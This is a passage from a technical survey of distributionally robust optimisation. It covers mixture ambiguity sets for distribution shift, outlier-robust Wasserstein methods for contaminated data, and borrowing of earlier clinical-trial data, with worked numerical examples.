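where the weights $\beta_k$ are non-negative, sum to 1 and stay within a chosen distance of a reference set of weights. The inputs come from unlabelled target records and can move within a small ball of order infinity, which measures distance between features extracted by a neural network.

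In the graduate example, the share of high earners falls from 58.5% in the source to 36% in the target, but a ball of label flips still favoured predicting high incomes. Suppose a second source has a share of 33%. If the two sources can be mixed in any proportion, the mixtures cover every share between 33% and 58.5%, including the target's. Across these mixtures, predicting high incomes is wrong for at most 67% of graduates, and predicting low incomes is wrong for at most 58.5%. A classifier that minimises the worst error rate therefore predicts low incomes, which is also the better prediction for the target.

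The set also applies the same weights to every input, so an adversary can't use one source's outcomes for graduates and another's for everyone else. But it gives no protection when the target falls outside the range of the sources. If 70% of graduates in the target had high incomes, predicting low incomes would be wrong for 70% of them.

After training on photographs of house numbers, the simplest version of the method recognised handwritten digits with 87.0% accuracy, using only ten unlabelled target images per digit. Ordinary source training reached 59.6%, and the best competing method reached 66.8%.

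It also improved accuracy on two benchmarks with misleading correlations, from 48.4% to 87.3% on bird photographs and from 35.5% to 85.0% on celebrity portraits. These gains are harder to interpret because each target contained only one group with one label, such as waterbirds photographed on land, so a classifier that called every bird a waterbird would have scored 100%. All the methods also used a few labelled target images for tuning.

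Every experiment also had only one real source, which the researchers split into ten random subsamples. If a group makes up 20% of a source, its share in random subsamples of 1,000 records typically varies by little more than one percentage point. Mixtures of such similar subsamples can't represent a large conditional shift. On coloured digits, where the correlation with colour was the obstacle, accuracy rose only from 0.9% to 7.5%.

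### How an outlier spoils the centre of the ball

Using any of these sets assumes that the data at its centre are correct. Suppose 100 temperature readings should all be 0, but one is mistyped as 1,000. The order-1 distance from this sample to the correct readings is 10, and the order-2 distance is 100. If the real temperature later rises by 0.5, an order-1 ball around the sample needs a radius of about 10.5 to include the new distribution, although the real shift is only 0.5.

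A larger radius doesn't correct the error either. Suppose the modeller estimates the temperature by minimising the worst-case expected squared error over an order-2 Wasserstein ball of radius $r$. This worst-case error is $(\sqrt M+r)^2$, where $M$ is the mean squared error on the sample. The sample mean, 10, minimises it at every radius.

For a shift after the decision and contamination before it, Blanchet and colleagues write the two problems as

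$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal P}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta,Z)]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_\theta\;\min_{Q\in\mathcal R}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta,Z)],$$

where $\mathcal P$ contains possible future distributions and $\mathcal R$ contains possible clean versions of the data. If $\mathcal R$ allows the modeller to discard one reading, the min-min problem discards the typing error and gives an estimate of 0. This optimism is a mistake if the reading of 1,000 was a real and dangerous event.

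### Trimming the data inside the ambiguity set

*Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023) keeps the min-max form but changes the distance. Its set contains distributions that lie within the radius of the data after a share ε of the probability is removed, and whose mean squared distance from a robust estimate of the centre is at most $\sigma^2$. This estimate could be a trimmed mean, which ignores extreme values.

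The limit on the spread is essential because the adversary chooses what to remove. Suppose ε is 1% and the radius is close to zero. Without the limit, the adversary would discard a correct reading and keep the typing error, whose weight would rise from 1/100 to 1/99. With the limit, if the estimated centre is 0 and σ is 5, the mean squared distance from the centre can't exceed 25. A weight $m$ on the reading of 1,000 adds $m\times1{,}000^2$ to that distance, so $m$ can be at most 0.000025 and the adversary has to discard almost all of the error's weight.

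For losses that are the largest of finitely many concave functions, Nietert and colleagues obtain a finite convex program. For order 1, they prove that the excess loss on clean data is at most a constant times the slope of the best model's loss times

$$r+\sqrt{d\,\varepsilon},$$

apart from sampling error. Here $d$ is the number of values in a record, and the data have a standard deviation of at most 1 in every direction. With 100 values and 1% contamination, the second term is 1. It falls to 0.1 if the best model's loss depends on only one linear combination of the values. To match these bounds without knowing all the settings, the modeller needs the rough size of the small perturbations and a rough value for either ε or σ.

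In July 2025, Li and colleagues criticised this approach in their paper on adversarial data contamination. They object that the error grows with the dimension. The bound for a single linear combination partly addresses this, but the general bounds on sampling error still improve very slowly with sample size in high dimensions. They also object that, as the radius shrinks to zero, the objective becomes a form of conditional value-at-risk, which emphasises the highest losses, the opposite of what cleaning the data requires. However, they state the problem without the limit on the spread. The temperature example suggests that this objection is serious if σ is very large or missing, but much weaker if σ is well chosen.

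### Cleaning the data before allowing for a shift

Li and colleagues propose an alternative that keeps the two problems separate. They use the Wasserstein distance of order 1, fixed labels and a linear model with a convex loss of bounded slope. The worst case then adds only the usual norm penalty to the average loss. This penalty doesn't depend on the data, so outliers can distort only the average loss.

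The training algorithm repeatedly computes weighted averages of the feature vectors, using a robust mean estimator to limit the influence of a corrupted minority. The resulting worst-case loss exceeds the best possible value by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of corrupted data. This bound does not depend on the number of features, although the required sample size grows with that number.

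This formulation becomes ordinary outlier-robust training when the radius is zero and standard Wasserstein DRO when ε is zero. Its guarantee covers a later shift, whereas Nietert and colleagues bound the loss on the clean distribution. But the formulation covers fewer models and excludes the square-root lasso because that method uses order 2.

Both approaches can treat a rare group as errors. If a modeller allows for 5% contamination and a real group makes up 3% of the data, the method may largely ignore it. A later subpopulation shift could make that group common.

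### Target data and missing features

Some of these repairs already use target data. Wang and colleagues' method needs labelled records from the current population, and the mixture method needs unlabelled target inputs and a few labels for tuning. The modeller can also use such records directly. In the two-feature example, a positive target record at $(1,-3)$ shows that the second feature can reverse, whereas a weighted cost requires the modeller to suspect this in advance.

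Adding a missing feature can be even more valuable. In the graduate example, that feature would separate speakers of the local business language, 60% of whom have high incomes, from non-speakers, 30% of whom do.

| Prediction for graduates | Error in the source | Error in the target |
|---|---|---|
| High income for all | 41.5% | 64% |
| Low income for all | 58.5% | 36% |
| High income for speakers only | 39.5% | 32% |

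An asymmetric label cost or a suitable mixture of sources can change the classifier from the one in the first row to the one in the second. The classifier in the third row requires the language feature and has the lowest error in both places. Adding English proficiency similarly helped the model moved from California to Puerto Rico.

Collecting data before deployment isn't always possible. A robot's manufacturer can't test it on every object it will encounter, and a lender may wait years to learn which borrowers repay. An ambiguity set based on information about the shift is most useful in these cases, but that information is also hardest to check in them.

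When some target data exist, a Wasserstein ball can help determine how much the source data add. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* considers a clinical trial that could borrow patient data from an earlier one. It centres the ball on the current trial and assumes that the earlier patients' distribution lies inside it. If the earlier patients' average has weight $q$ in a combined estimate, a radius $r$ allows a bias of up to $qr$. The proposed test subtracts the largest possible bias before declaring that a treatment works.

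Suppose the current trial has 100 patients, the earlier one has 900, and outcomes have a standard deviation of 10 in both. The table uses the weight that minimises the worst-case mean squared error of the estimated average, a simpler criterion than the paper's, which is based on statistical power.

| Radius | Weight on the earlier patients | Extra current patients that would help as much |
|---|---|---|
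| 0 | 0.90 | 900 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 90 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 11 |

If the two averages could differ by as much as 3 points, recruiting 11 more patients for the current trial would reduce the worst-case error as much as using the data from all 900 patients in the earlier trial.
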